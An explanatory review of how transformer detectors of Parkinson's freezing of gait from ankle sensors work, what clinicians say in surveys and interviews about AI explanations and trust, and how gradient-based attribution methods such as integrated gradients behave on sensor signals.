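# Explaining transformer predictions from wearable and clinical sensors to the clinicians who use them

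## How a transformer reads a sensor signal, and what an explanation of it would be

Wearable and clinical sensors, such as a motion sensor on the ankle or electrodes on the scalp or chest, record signals from the body as streams of numbers. Software that turns these streams into a medical judgement, such as "this is a seizure" or "this person's walking has frozen", increasingly uses the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer typically gives a score for each stretch of signal without any reasons. Engineers call such a model a black box because users can inspect its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other. Explainable AI is the field that tries to supply the reasons. For sensor data, it usually produces a coloured map over the signal that marks the parts that contributed most to the score.

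The main example will be freezing of gait, a symptom of Parkinson's disease. *What is new in Freezing of Gait?* (Gülke and Lewis, 2026) sets out the 2026 consensus definition, which describes sudden episodes in which a person cannot step effectively despite trying to. Patients often say their feet feel glued to the floor. Freezing causes falls, and a sound or vibration at the right moment can help a person walk on, so a device that detected each episode as it began would be useful.

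A team at the College of William and Mary and Virginia Commonwealth University presented a device of this kind, FM-FoG, in 2025. Ankle sensors send their readings to a phone, which runs a small transformer, and a detected freeze triggers a vibration. On a Google Pixel 8a, a budget phone, the transformer processes a stretch of signal in about 14 milliseconds. An even smaller network activates the transformer only when the wearer stands or walks, because freezing does not happen while sitting.

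The team recorded 23 people with Parkinson's disease for just under four hours in total, during which they froze 528 times. It cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 1.28 seconds, about 30% of which showed freezing. It trained the model on 16 patients and tested it on the other seven, over 25 random splits. The average F1 score on the unseen patients was 98.5%. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that were real freezes) with recall (the share of real freezes that raised an alarm), and it is high only when both are.

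On the same test, LLaMA2-7b, a general-purpose language model, scored an F1 of 59.1%, with 71.1% accuracy and 50.5% precision. A program that always answers "no freeze" would get the same scores, to within rounding, if 71.1% of the windows contain no freeze and F1 is averaged over freezing and non-freezing windows, weighted by their numbers. Its F1 on the freezing windows alone would be zero. On those assumptions, FM-FoG's F1 of 98.5% should be compared with a baseline of about 59%. "Unseen" is also a little generous, because the model was pretrained on unlabelled recordings from five datasets, including the team's own.

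The team's later results are lower. In *FoGConcept*, Chi, Clapham and colleagues (2026) tested a close relative of the model on the same 23 patients, leaving out one patient at a time. F1 was 92.0%, or 94.2% when the model combined windows of three lengths. They also trained it from scratch on 22 other patients, whose recordings Borzì, Demrozi and colleagues (2026) describe in *A multi-level annotated sensor dataset of gait freezing manifestations and severity*. On these patients, F1 fell to 83.1% and AUROC was 0.871. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen freezing window gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-freezing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

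F1 scores from different studies are hard to compare because F1 depends on the alarm threshold and on how common freezing is. AUROC depends on neither, so a model with a better AUROC can have a worse F1. In *Deep Learning for Freezing of Gait Detection* (Lin and Grewal, 2026), the final F1 was 0.55 when training stopped at the best F1 and 0.37 when it stopped at the best AUROC. *Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial measurement units* (Yang, Carlon and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on 85 people in Leuven and tested it on six outside cohorts. The detector's agreement with experts on the share of time spent frozen fell from 0.886 to 0.562, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but its F1, scored strictly trial by trial, rose from 0.291 to 0.390 because the outside patients froze more.

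FM-FoG discusses a different obstacle. It describes its model as a black box and says this may hinder adoption, because healthcare providers typically need explainable predictions before they trust them and act on them. It proposes pictures of the model's attention and gradient-based attribution as remedies, but neither has been built yet. The claim about clinicians may well be right, but the paper supports it with no interview, survey or trial. The only reference in that passage is to a review of federated learning, a way of training models across hospitals without pooling the data.

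### From the ankle to a probability

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three perpendicular axes. Its readings include the effect of gravity, so a sensor on a resting foot reads about 9.8 metres per second squared overall. A gyroscope measures how fast the sensor rotates around each axis, in degrees per second. A device with both is called an inertial measurement unit, or IMU.

In the traces that Chi and colleagues print, ordinary walking appears as regular peaks of acceleration that alternate between the left and right foot. A turn on the spot appears in the gyroscope signal as a broad hump from one foot, then a similar one from the other. Shuffling is subtler, with the gyroscope showing the feet still rotating as if to step while the acceleration stays weak and irregular. The rotation signal may be the more informative of the two. In earlier work on their dataset, Borzì and colleagues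 reached an AUROC of 0.920 with the ankle gyroscope alone, 0.889 with the ankle accelerometer alone, and only 0.638 with a wrist sensor.

The sensors in the FM-FoG study took 100 readings a second, so a window of 1.28 seconds holds 128 time steps. At each step the two ankle sensors together give twelve numbers, three for acceleration and three for rotation from each foot. A language model splits text into fragments of words called tokens, and here each token is one time step. The network's first layer converts the readings at each time step into a list of 128 numbers and adds a code for the token's place in the sequence, so that the order of events isn't lost. FM-FoG also adds a code for where on the body the sensor sits.

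The tokens then pass through six layers of attention. In each layer, the network computes a set of weights for every token, with one weight for each token in the window. The weights in a set lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the network uses them to mix information from the other tokens into this one. For example, the token for the moment the right foot lands could draw heavily on the token for the previous landing, so the network can represent a rhythm that no single moment contains. Each layer does this eight times in parallel, with different weights each time. One window therefore has 128 × 128 × 8 × 6 weights, or 786,432, so anyone drawing a picture of attention has to select or average them.

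After the last layer, the model averages the 128 tokens into one list of numbers, and a small final layer turns that list into a probability that the window shows freezing. An alarm sounds if the probability passes a threshold. During training, a window counted as freezing only if the patient froze within its final 30%, roughly the last 0.4 seconds. This rule suits a device that must react quickly, but it also affects what the model learns to use.

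### What would count as an explanation

Suppose the probability is 0.93. An attribution is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the 0.93. With 128 time steps and twelve readings at each, there are 1,536 parts to score. An attribution map is the signal coloured by those scores. Gradient-based methods start from how much the output would change if a reading changed slightly, while attention maps show the attention weights instead. Some detectors already come with maps. For example, *WaveFoG* (2026), which describes another transformer for freezing, includes saliency maps over time that are meant to show which stretches of gait drove each prediction.

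A map can be judged by its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws this distinction in an opinion piece about language models, and its terms are now common elsewhere.

An explanation can be convincing without being faithful to the model. Suppose, as an invented example, that the patients who froze most happened to wear a loose ankle strap, and that the detector's score depends on the strap's rattle. Someone then adds a display that shades every stretch where the legs tremble at three to eight cycles a second, a classic sign of freezing. A neurologist would find this display convincing, but it would be wrong about this model. A faithful map would shade the rattle, which would look absurd, but the neurologist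 needs that map because it shows that the detector is unreliable.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their performance improves, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. So better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful.

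Expert approval does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. If that is right, a clinician who says that a heatmap makes sense has reported only on its plausibility. Testing faithfulness takes experiments on the model, such as deleting the highlighted part of the input and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, and it treats the problem as unsolved. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and particular inputs.

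### Why a trace is harder to judge than a picture

Even plausibility is easier to check on an image than on a sensor signal. If a model reports pneumonia, a radiologist expects the heatmap to highlight the part of the lung that looks diseased, and can see both at once. *Evaluating Explainability*, by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2025), used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them containing a lesion in a known position, and measured how far each heatmap overlapped the lesion. One of the two heatmap methods tested did much better than the other.

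A trace from the ankle offers no such target. Experts diagnose a freeze from video, frame by frame, and even then two raters do not always agree. The trace lacks much of the information they use. *Where Does EEG Help Wearable Freezing of Gait Detection?* (2026) reports that a freeze without movement, a voluntary stop, standing still and a slow pivot turn all produce similar leg signals. A map that shades a flat line at 9.8 m/s² may therefore be marking a freeze or a person who is simply standing still. The difference is whether the person is trying to step, and in a motionless freeze an ankle sensor may not record that attempt.

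Trembling is also hard to show on a map that colours each time step separately. At three to eight cycles a second, it repeats about four to ten times in a 1.28-second window, and the rhythm exists only across many time steps. The map has no natural way to show that this frequency mattered, so a clinician could interpret a few scattered bright points in many ways. Bright points at the right-hand edge of the window might mean that the freeze began there, or only that the training labels depended on the final 30% of the window.

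Still, experts can read some traces. Chi and colleagues identified nine patterns inside their model that influenced its output and showed three specialists the signals that activated each pattern most strongly. The specialists, who had more than 20 years' experience between them, independently described the movement in their own words. At least two of the three agreed on eight of the nine patterns, and all three agreed on five. The group later used the source videos to settle differences in wording. A clinician with a phone and a patient at home would have neither such clear examples nor the videos.

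### Trust and reliance

FM-FoG's developers want explanations to build trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of research on how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the system can be depended on, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, whether people follow the advice. A neurologist might distrust a detector but follow it because the clinic is full, while another might trust it but regularly overrule it.

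The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Measuring reliance matters because if a detector is right nine times in ten, a doctor who accepts everything it reports will also be right nine times in ten, without catching a single error. An explanation that raised her trust would not improve her decisions, but one that helped her spot the case the detector got wrong would.

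Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI with objective metrics. Interventions meant to improve it had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty experiments recruited novices and only two recruited people who knew the subject matter or worked with AI, so this literature provides very little evidence yet about neurologists.

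## What clinicians say in surveys and interviews

Most surveys and interviews about AI and its explanations have been with clinicians in intensive care, cardiology and psychiatry rather than in movement disorder clinics. These clinicians usually welcome the idea of an explanation, but it is much less clear whether the lack of one is the main reason they distrust AI.

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct numbers, from a survey of 57 doctors, nurses and other staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency medicine. Forty-five (79%) agreed that understanding an AI system's output increases trust, but only 27 (47%) agreed that AI provides reliable insights. The team interprets the gap of 32 percentage points as a sign that trust depends on transparency, but this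 inference is weak because the first statement concerns trust in general and the second concerns AI's performance. A doctor who has seen an AI tool make mistakes could easily accept the first and reject the second. Also, 35 of the 57 had never used AI in clinical practice and could only guess how an explanation would affect them.

Forty-five respondents also agreed that overreliance on AI puts patients at risk. At least 33 people must therefore have agreed both that explanations would increase their trust and that overreliance is a risk.

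Trust also depended heavily on the patient's condition. For a stable patient on a ward, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations, but this fell to 47% for a deteriorating patient and 44% for a critically ill one. Only the patient's condition changed between the questions, so the AI's opacity can't be the only reason for distrust. In interviews, however, five clinicians who worked through an imagined case of septic shock were more sceptical of AI for routine steps, such as the first fluids, than for harder choices later on. Five interviews are too few to overturn the survey result, but the clinicians' answer makes sense because they need little help with steps that follow a protocol.

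### When clinicians want an explanation

For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 staff at a clinic in South Carolina a prototype that displays an HIV patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer keeps the virus suppressed. One participant said they would open the explanation if the system rated a patient high risk and they thought the risk was moderate or low, but probably wouldn't if the rating matched their own impression.

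Other staff wanted the explanation so they could act on it. The prototype used LIME, which approximates a complex model around one patient with a much simpler one and lists the factors that affected the score. A participant who saw that half of a patient's risk came from lack of transport would fix the transport first. Another said, "At the end of the day, I need something to intervene on," and had little use for the risk score itself because the viral load already shows who is in trouble.

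These are reactions to a mock-up with static screens. The risk levels were illustrations, not the model's output for those patients, and the researchers told the participants so. Nobody had to deal with a real prediction that was wrong. Only six of the 16 participants were doctors or nurse practitioners, and the rest included pharmacists, social workers and a case manager.

Clinicians have fewer chances to disagree in this way with a freezing detector. FM-FoG sends its vibration straight to the patient, with no clinician present. A neurologist would more likely look at a summary weeks later, notice that the device counted, say, 40 freezes when the patient remembers five, and want to know why. That neurologist would need an explanation that covers many alarms at once, whereas an attribution map covers one window of signal.

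Explanations of the same prediction can also disagree, because different methods can pick out different inputs. To test how much this bothers clinicians, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026). The interviews were about a tool that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient may deteriorate. For each alert, the screen listed the three main factors according to each of two methods. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm first, and the second left it out. For another patient, both methods listed the triggering vital sign, but in different positions.

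The participants were largely unconcerned that the two lists explaining the model conflicted, as long as the alert was right. One senior doctor said that in medicine different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong. This is sensible at the bedside, where staff would check the patient whichever list they saw. But the clinicians' satisfaction is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model, since they were content with two that conflicted. One doctor preferred the list that "fits with my ground truth", which is a judgement of plausibility.

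The researchers used only cases in which the alert was correct, so they couldn't test whether conflicting explanations help clinicians notice a wrong alert, which might be when such explanations are most useful. The researchers also conclude that clinicians need explanations less as they get used to a tool. That may be true, but they interviewed each person only once, and none of the 14 reported using an AI-driven tool at work.

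### Which explanations they like, and how they misread them

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) compared three kinds of explanation for a single prediction. They interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that uses seven blood values to estimate the risk that a patient's heart failure will soon worsen. The first explanation used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs, and showed each input's share as a coloured bar. The second was counterfactual and showed a table of changed blood values that would have lowered the predicted risk. The third gave a simple rule with thresholds for two of the values.

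Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP bars first. They found the bars quick to read, and ten said the bars agreed with their own clinical reasoning. One cardiologist had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, to matter most, and was pleased that it did. The two-value rule did badly because it told cardiologists what they already knew. The counterfactual table interested them but took too long to read, and some of its scenarios were medically absurd. One participant said that the suggested sodium level of 155 would be incompatible with life, and that a reader might wrongly order a transfusion because the table linked higher haemoglobin to lower risk.

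Participants misread the formats even though the interviewers had briefly explained each one beforehand. Six took the rows of the counterfactual table for successive measurements, when each row was a separate hypothetical. Seven were unsure about parts of the SHAP chart. More worryingly, nine thought the SHAP chart indicated how accurate the prediction was. It shows which inputs raised or lowered the score, and those inputs can look plausible even when the prediction is wrong.

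These findings all concern one patient and a model trained on laboratory results from 118 patients, with no data over time. Even so, one cardiologist asked for the trend, because a steep rise in a value can matter more than the value itself. Participants in the Australian interviews also wanted trends. These requests suggest that clinicians would want explanations of sensor data to describe changes over time.

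Six of the 14 Australian clinicians also wanted the tool to show how confident it was, or where it might be biased. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, built a display of uncertainty into a tool for psychologists at a Danish online clinic. The tool uses questionnaire answers to suggest which of four treatments suits a patient. It plots the spread of probabilities for each treatment and lists the answers that count for and against it, in a format close to the questionnaire scores that psychologists already use.

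The psychologists tried the tool on synthetic patients while thinking aloud. They liked seeing the uncertainty, because they expect some cases to be ambiguous. Although the explanations were designed around their way of working, they would rely on the tool only for low-risk work such as screening before an interview, and only if it flagged suicide risk. They also wanted continuing evidence of how well it performed.

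### Clinicians who work with signals from the body

None of the studies so far showed clinicians data from a movement sensor. Clinicians who treat Parkinson's disease seem to want such data. *Need for personalized monitoring of Parkinson's disease* (2023) reports a survey of 25 neurologists, 55 nurses and 86 physiotherapists, who rated the potential of wearable sensors to help monitor patients at about 5.5 out of 7 on average. All three professions ranked freezing of gait third among the symptoms most worth monitoring. The benefit they mentioned most often was more objective measurement. Only 29% of the invited neurologists replied, and those who were keen on wearable sensors may have been more likely to do so. The survey also asked about sensors only as measuring instruments, so it doesn't show how these clinicians would react to a neural network's predictions from the measurements.

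Seals, Pilloni and colleagues (2022), in *Are They Doing Better In The Clinic Or At Home?*, showed ten clinicians who treat multiple sclerosis a prototype display of walking data from sensors on the patient's shoes. The main screen was a heatmap of six months of walking, blue for better and red for worse. The clinicians wanted a summary they could take in at a glance, with the detail available underneath. They also wanted to know whether the patient was at home or in the clinic, used a walking aid or had just changed medication. One gave the example of a patient with Parkinson's disease who arrives exhausted after a morning at a boxing class.

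This finding is a problem for explaining a freezing detector, because an attribution map over an ankle signal can show which half-second raised the score but contains no information about the boxing class or the last dose of medication. Seals and colleagues recommend that software that makes predictions from gait data should show which measurements it used and how it weighted them. The advice is reasonable, but the prototype contained no predictive model, so the ten clinicians had no such explanation to react to.

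The study closest in subject to freezing of gait is *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (Alves, Alhussein and colleagues, 2025). They ran online workshops with 24 participants, of whom only six were health professionals: two general practitioners, two neurologists and two specialists in movement disorders. The project had not yet built its tools, so the discussion was about AI in general. One professional said that doctors tend to oppose things they cannot see, and that understanding how AI works would demystify it. Another wanted every explanation to use the same standard figures, so that non-neurologists would not have to interpret a new format each time.

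Brain signals raise many of the same problems as gait signals, and the evidence on them is better. For *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) interviewed 20 neurologists, neurosurgeons and psychiatrists in Germany and Switzerland about devices that read brain activity and automatically adjust electrical stimulation. Nine of the 20 saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm or its number of layers. Six accepted that such models are opaque and were willing to use them anyway, and some compared them to established treatments that work even though nobody fully understands why.

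Three of the 20 participants, all interested in research, wanted access to the raw data behind the AI's decisions. One of them felt "a bit in a black box situation" without it. So few participants asked for this that it would be a mistake to build a product around it. Nine wanted charts and summary statistics of the training data so that they could judge whether it resembled their own patients. Only three showed an interest in attributions or what-if scenarios without being prompted. However, the interviewers were asking about devices in general, and more participants might have been interested if they had seen a good example.

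### Reasons for distrust, and what an explanation could do

Six reasons for distrust recur in these studies. The table begins with those that explaining a single prediction could do the most to address.

| Reason | Examples from clinicians | What an explanation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | All 57 respondents in Darla and colleagues rated transparency important or very important | Address it directly, if the explanation is faithful |
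| Conflict with their own judgement | 12 of 14 in Rahman and colleagues linked trust to agreement with their own reasoning | Show where the model and the clinician part ways |
| Doubt about accuracy | 6 of 14 in Rahman and colleagues put accurate predictions above accurate explanations | Expose some bad reasons, but give no error rate |
| Training data unlike their own patients | 4 of 20 in Schopp and colleagues | Very little; a description of the data would do more |
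| Liability | Prescribers in Wu and colleagues | Help to justify a decision; the responsibility stays |
| Workflow | 7 of the 22 AI users in Darla and colleagues | Nothing, and it may take up more time |

None of the studies asked clinicians to rank these six reasons, so the share of the distrust that an explanation would remove is unknown. As a rough estimate, an explanation could deal with opacity and many conflicts of judgement, help somewhat with doubts about accuracy, and do very little about the other reasons.

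The best case for using explanations to check accuracy comes from a clinician interviewed by Schopp and colleagues. In a project with a start-up, an algorithm's predictions turned out to depend on a hormone level. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician called it complete nonsense, because the hormone level merely reflected a medication that only very sick patients received. The clinician could catch an error the engineers had missed because the input had a name and a medical meaning, which a highlighted stretch of an accelerometer trace lacks.

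The worry about training data is particularly relevant to Parkinson's disease. Clinicians in the same study pointed out that tremor differs greatly between patients and asked whether the data covered those differences. One professional in the workshops run by Alves and colleagues said that the pull test, in which an examiner tugs a patient backwards to check their balance, gives highly variable results, and that tremor and stiffness are also hard to measure consistently. If experts supply inconsistent labels, a model will learn from them, and an attribution map of its predictions won't show that the labels were poor. These problems call for better data and for tests on patients like the clinician's own.

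Another workshop participant compared AI to a CT scanner, saying that nobody blames the scanner and the doctor is responsible for the interpretation. An explanation might help the doctor defend a decision afterwards. In the HIV clinic, prescribers were more likely than other staff to bring up liability and their authority to decide, which suggests that the people who would have to answer for a mistake are most concerned about liability.

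Disruption to workflow may be the source of resistance that developers of explanations most often underestimate. The Emory respondents rated six conditions for adopting an AI tool, and not disrupting their work scored highest, at 4.47 out of 5. Half of the Australian participants wanted explanations that were short, simple and optional. Every map, chart or table takes time to read, so an explanation that eases other concerns can still increase resistance by disrupting work.

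No study here separates transformers from other opaque models. The prototypes for HIV and heart failure used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and the Emory survey asked about "AI" in general. One doctor in the neurotechnology interviews admitted not really understanding the difference between a random forest and a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. It is hard to see why clinicians like this one would distrust a transformer more than another model with the same error rate. The concern about black boxes in FM-FoG may apply to transformers, but these interviews don't show that it applies to them more than to other opaque models.

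### Why stated wishes are weak evidence

People asked whether they want an explanation have little reason to say no, because saying yes commits them to nothing. Their stated preferences can also conflict. In the Emory interviews, all 11 interviewees stressed the importance of explainability, yet eight preferred a version of an alert that did not mention AI. The two versions differed in other ways too, and 11 people is a small group, but it is still odd for people who value transparency to prefer an alert that doesn't disclose its source.

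Ten of the same 11 interviewees preferred an alert suggesting a change to a patient's fluids that they could accept over one that made the change automatically and let them cancel it. Darla and colleagues warn that the preferred design may work less well, since earlier research suggests that clinicians comply less often with less intrusive alerts. They call this the preference-effectiveness paradox. Explanations could easily have a similar problem. Clinicians may ask for them but leave them unopened on a busy day, and may do no better when they do read them.

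The answers in these studies are probably more favorable to AI and to explanations than those from a typical clinic would be, because of who took part and who ran the studies. The Emory team couldn't calculate a response rate, and several of its members were investigators in the trial that supplied the alert. The Parkinson's workshops admitted only people with a basic understanding of AI. Haas and colleagues recruited through professional networks, and one of their two interviewers had helped develop the prototype under discussion.

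Interviewers can also change the answers. *From Dyad to Triad* (Rajpura and Meena, 2026) is a rare record of this, because the researchers checked their own transcripts for it. They asked three stroke survivors and three family caregivers in India what a rehabilitation device controlled by brain signals should explain to its users. Two doctors led the conversations, so the study is not direct evidence of what clinicians want. One participant asked twice for a small report, but a doctor summarized the group as wanting the full one. When the group discussed whether to believe the doctor or the machine, the other doctor admitted, "If I wasn't here, you'd say machine."

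A cardiologist is under less pressure to please an interviewer than a stroke patient questioned by their own physician. But the cardiologist will still notice that the interviewer has brought three explanations to discuss, and this may influence the answers. A more informative study would give clinicians predictions that are sometimes wrong, let them choose whether to open the explanation, and record what they decide.

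## Gradient-based attribution on time-series data

FM-FoG proposes gradient-based attribution as a way to show clinicians why its detector raised an alarm. Most of these methods appeared between 2013 and 2017 and were first tested mainly on images. Medical researchers have since applied them to signals. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam et al., 2026) applied 12 attribution methods, including plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and Grad-CAM, to electrocardiograms. The formulas need no change for signals, but applying them to ankle-sensor data requires several choices that rarely arise with photographs, and the finished map doesn't show clinicians what those choices were.

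A made-up detector with only two inputs is enough to compare the methods. Its score is

F = min(1, x1 + 0.5·x2)

The score rises twice as fast with x1 as with x2 until it reaches its maximum of 1. On a window where both readings are 2, the weighted sum is 3, so the score is capped at 1. Real detectors level off similarly, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

### The plain gradient

The gradient of the score with respect to a reading is the rate at which the score changes when that reading changes slightly. Backpropagation computes gradients by starting at the output and working back through the layers. Training uses it to adjust the model's weights, and continuing the same calculation back to the input gives one gradient for each of the 1,536 readings in a freezing window.

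Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew these numbers as a picture, which they called a saliency map:

saliency of reading i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

The reasoning behind gradient-based attribution starts from a linear model, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where S is the model's score for the class in question and the size of each weight shows how much its input matters. A neural network isn't linear, but it is almost linear close to a particular input, and the gradients of S at that input are the weights of this local approximation.

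S is the detector's score before the last step converts it to a probability, p. The gradient of p equals the gradient of S multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is 0.065 when p is 0.93 and 0.001 when p is 0.999, so a gradient map of p fades as the detector's prediction becomes more certain. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) also recommends explaining S rather than p.

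The toy detector shows the main fault of the plain gradient, which researchers call saturation. At (2, 2) the score is at its maximum, so a slight change in either reading doesn't change it, and both gradients are zero. The attribution map is therefore blank even though the alarm is at full strength. Deleting the readings one at a time doesn't help either, because the score stays at 1 when only x1 or only x2 is set to zero.

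Gradients from different sensors have different units. An accelerometer's gradient is the change in score per metre per second squared, and a gyroscope's is the change per degree per second. Switching the accelerometer to units of g, the acceleration due to gravity, multiplies its gradients by 9.8, although the patient and the detector are unchanged. A saliency map that compares the two sensors therefore means little unless the engineer first puts the readings on a common scale.

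### Gradient times input, and SmoothGrad

Multiplying each gradient by its reading removes the units:

score of reading i = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Gradient × input also accounts for the reading's size and sign. For a linear model, the result is exactly wᵢxᵢ, the amount the reading adds to the output. For the toy detector, it is 2 × 0, so saturation still produces an attribution of zero.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that multiplying by the input prevents a reading of zero from ever appearing on the map. For example, if black pixels have the value zero, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the method as an implicit comparison with an input of all zeros.

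Gradient-times-input scores can also jump at thresholds. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a ReLU first subtracts 10 from a reading. At a reading of 9.99, the output and the score are both zero. At 10.01, the output is 0.01 but the score is 10.01. The score exceeds the output by 10 because the attribution map leaves out the constant that the unit subtracts.

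SmoothGrad addresses a different fault, the speckle that covers most saliency maps. Smilkov and colleagues changed an image by amounts too small to see and found that the gradient of a single pixel swung sharply, even though the classification stayed the same. They proposed averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

SmoothGrad averages the ordinary gradient map, M, over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise. *SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* (2017) recommends noise of 10–20% of the input's range and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses nearly the same settings, with 5–20% noise and about 50 copies.

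It is less clear whether the speckle is an error. Smilkov and colleagues admit that a speckled map might faithfully describe a network that does depend on scattered pixels. They also judged their results by eye, so they showed only that the maps look better.

I would be wary of copying those settings to gait data.

 

If the accelerations in a window span 20 m/s², noise of 10–20% means random changes of 2–4 m/s², which could easily hide the weak, irregular acceleration of a shuffling foot. SmoothGrad doesn't fix saturation either. With noise of 0.4 on each reading, the toy detector's sum would drop below its ceiling in about four of every million noisy copies, so the gradient averaged over 50 copies would almost certainly still be zero.

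### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found it hard to tell by experiment whether a strange attribution map came from a bad method or a bad model. They therefore began with properties that any attribution method should have. Each method compares the input with a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of whatever the model detects.

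- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one reading only, and the model's outputs for them differ, that reading must get a non-zero score.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions, however their insides differ.
- **Completeness:** the scores must add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.

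The plain gradient does not satisfy sensitivity. If the toy detector's input changes from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the score goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at (2, 0) is zero.

Integrated gradients has all three properties. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, adds up the gradients on the way, and multiplies the total for each reading by the distance that the reading has moved:

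IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the toy detector with baseline (0, 0), both readings equal 2α along the line and their weighted sum is 3α, so the score rises until α = 1/3 and is flat from then on. The gradients are 1 and 0.5 while the score rises and 0 afterwards, so the gradient at the input alone would attribute nothing to either reading. Averaging the gradients along the whole line gives x1 an attribution of 2 × 1/3 × 1 = 2/3 and x2 an attribution of 2 × 1/3 × 0.5 = 1/3. These add up to 1, which is the total increase in the score.

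Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate it to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Readers can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in the model's output, which should be equal by completeness. In the toy example, 20 points give scores of 0.6 and 0.3, whose sum is 10% too low, and 100 points give 0.66 and 0.33, whose sum is 1% too low.

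A curved path would also give complete scores, but they would be different. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. This is a good reason to prefer the straight line, but it doesn't help in choosing a baseline.

### Zero is free fall

Now let x1 measure how fast the foot rotates and x2 be vertical acceleration in units of g. An accelerometer at rest reads 1 g because it registers the force holding it up against gravity, and it reads zero only in free fall. The baseline (0, 0) therefore represents a leg in free fall rather than one standing still, which would be (0, 1).

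With standing still as the baseline, the toy detector's weighted sum is 0.5 + 2.5α, which reaches the ceiling of 1 at α = 0.2. The attribution scores are 2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 for x1 and 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for x2. They sum to 0.5, the difference between the detector's output of 1 and its output of 0.5 for standing still.

| Baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), free fall | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
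| (0, 1), standing still | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The detector and window are the same in both rows, but vertical acceleration's share of the credit drops from a third to a fifth. The effect is clearer for the input (2, 1), where the foot rotates but the vertical reading is only gravity. The free-fall baseline gives x2 a score of 0.2, while the standing baseline gives it 0, as a clinician would expect for an axis on which nothing happened. In a real recording, the free-fall baseline could credit gravity at all 128 time steps.

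A gyroscope reads zero when the sensor is still, but an accelerometer registers gravity. A sensible "standing still" baseline for an ankle sensor would therefore combine zeros for the gyroscope with a constant 9.8 m/s² for the accelerometer, in the direction set by the sensor's orientation.

Standing still may also be a poor baseline because the detector may score it highly. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to choose a baseline with a score near zero, but an ankle sensor's readings during a motionless freeze are much like those during standing. If the detector gives standing a high score, there is little difference in score to distribute among the readings, as the toy example shows. Ordinary walking is an alternative. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" A neurologist needs a walking baseline to learn how a freeze differs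 from the patient's normal gait, but a standing one to investigate whether the device confuses freezing with standing.

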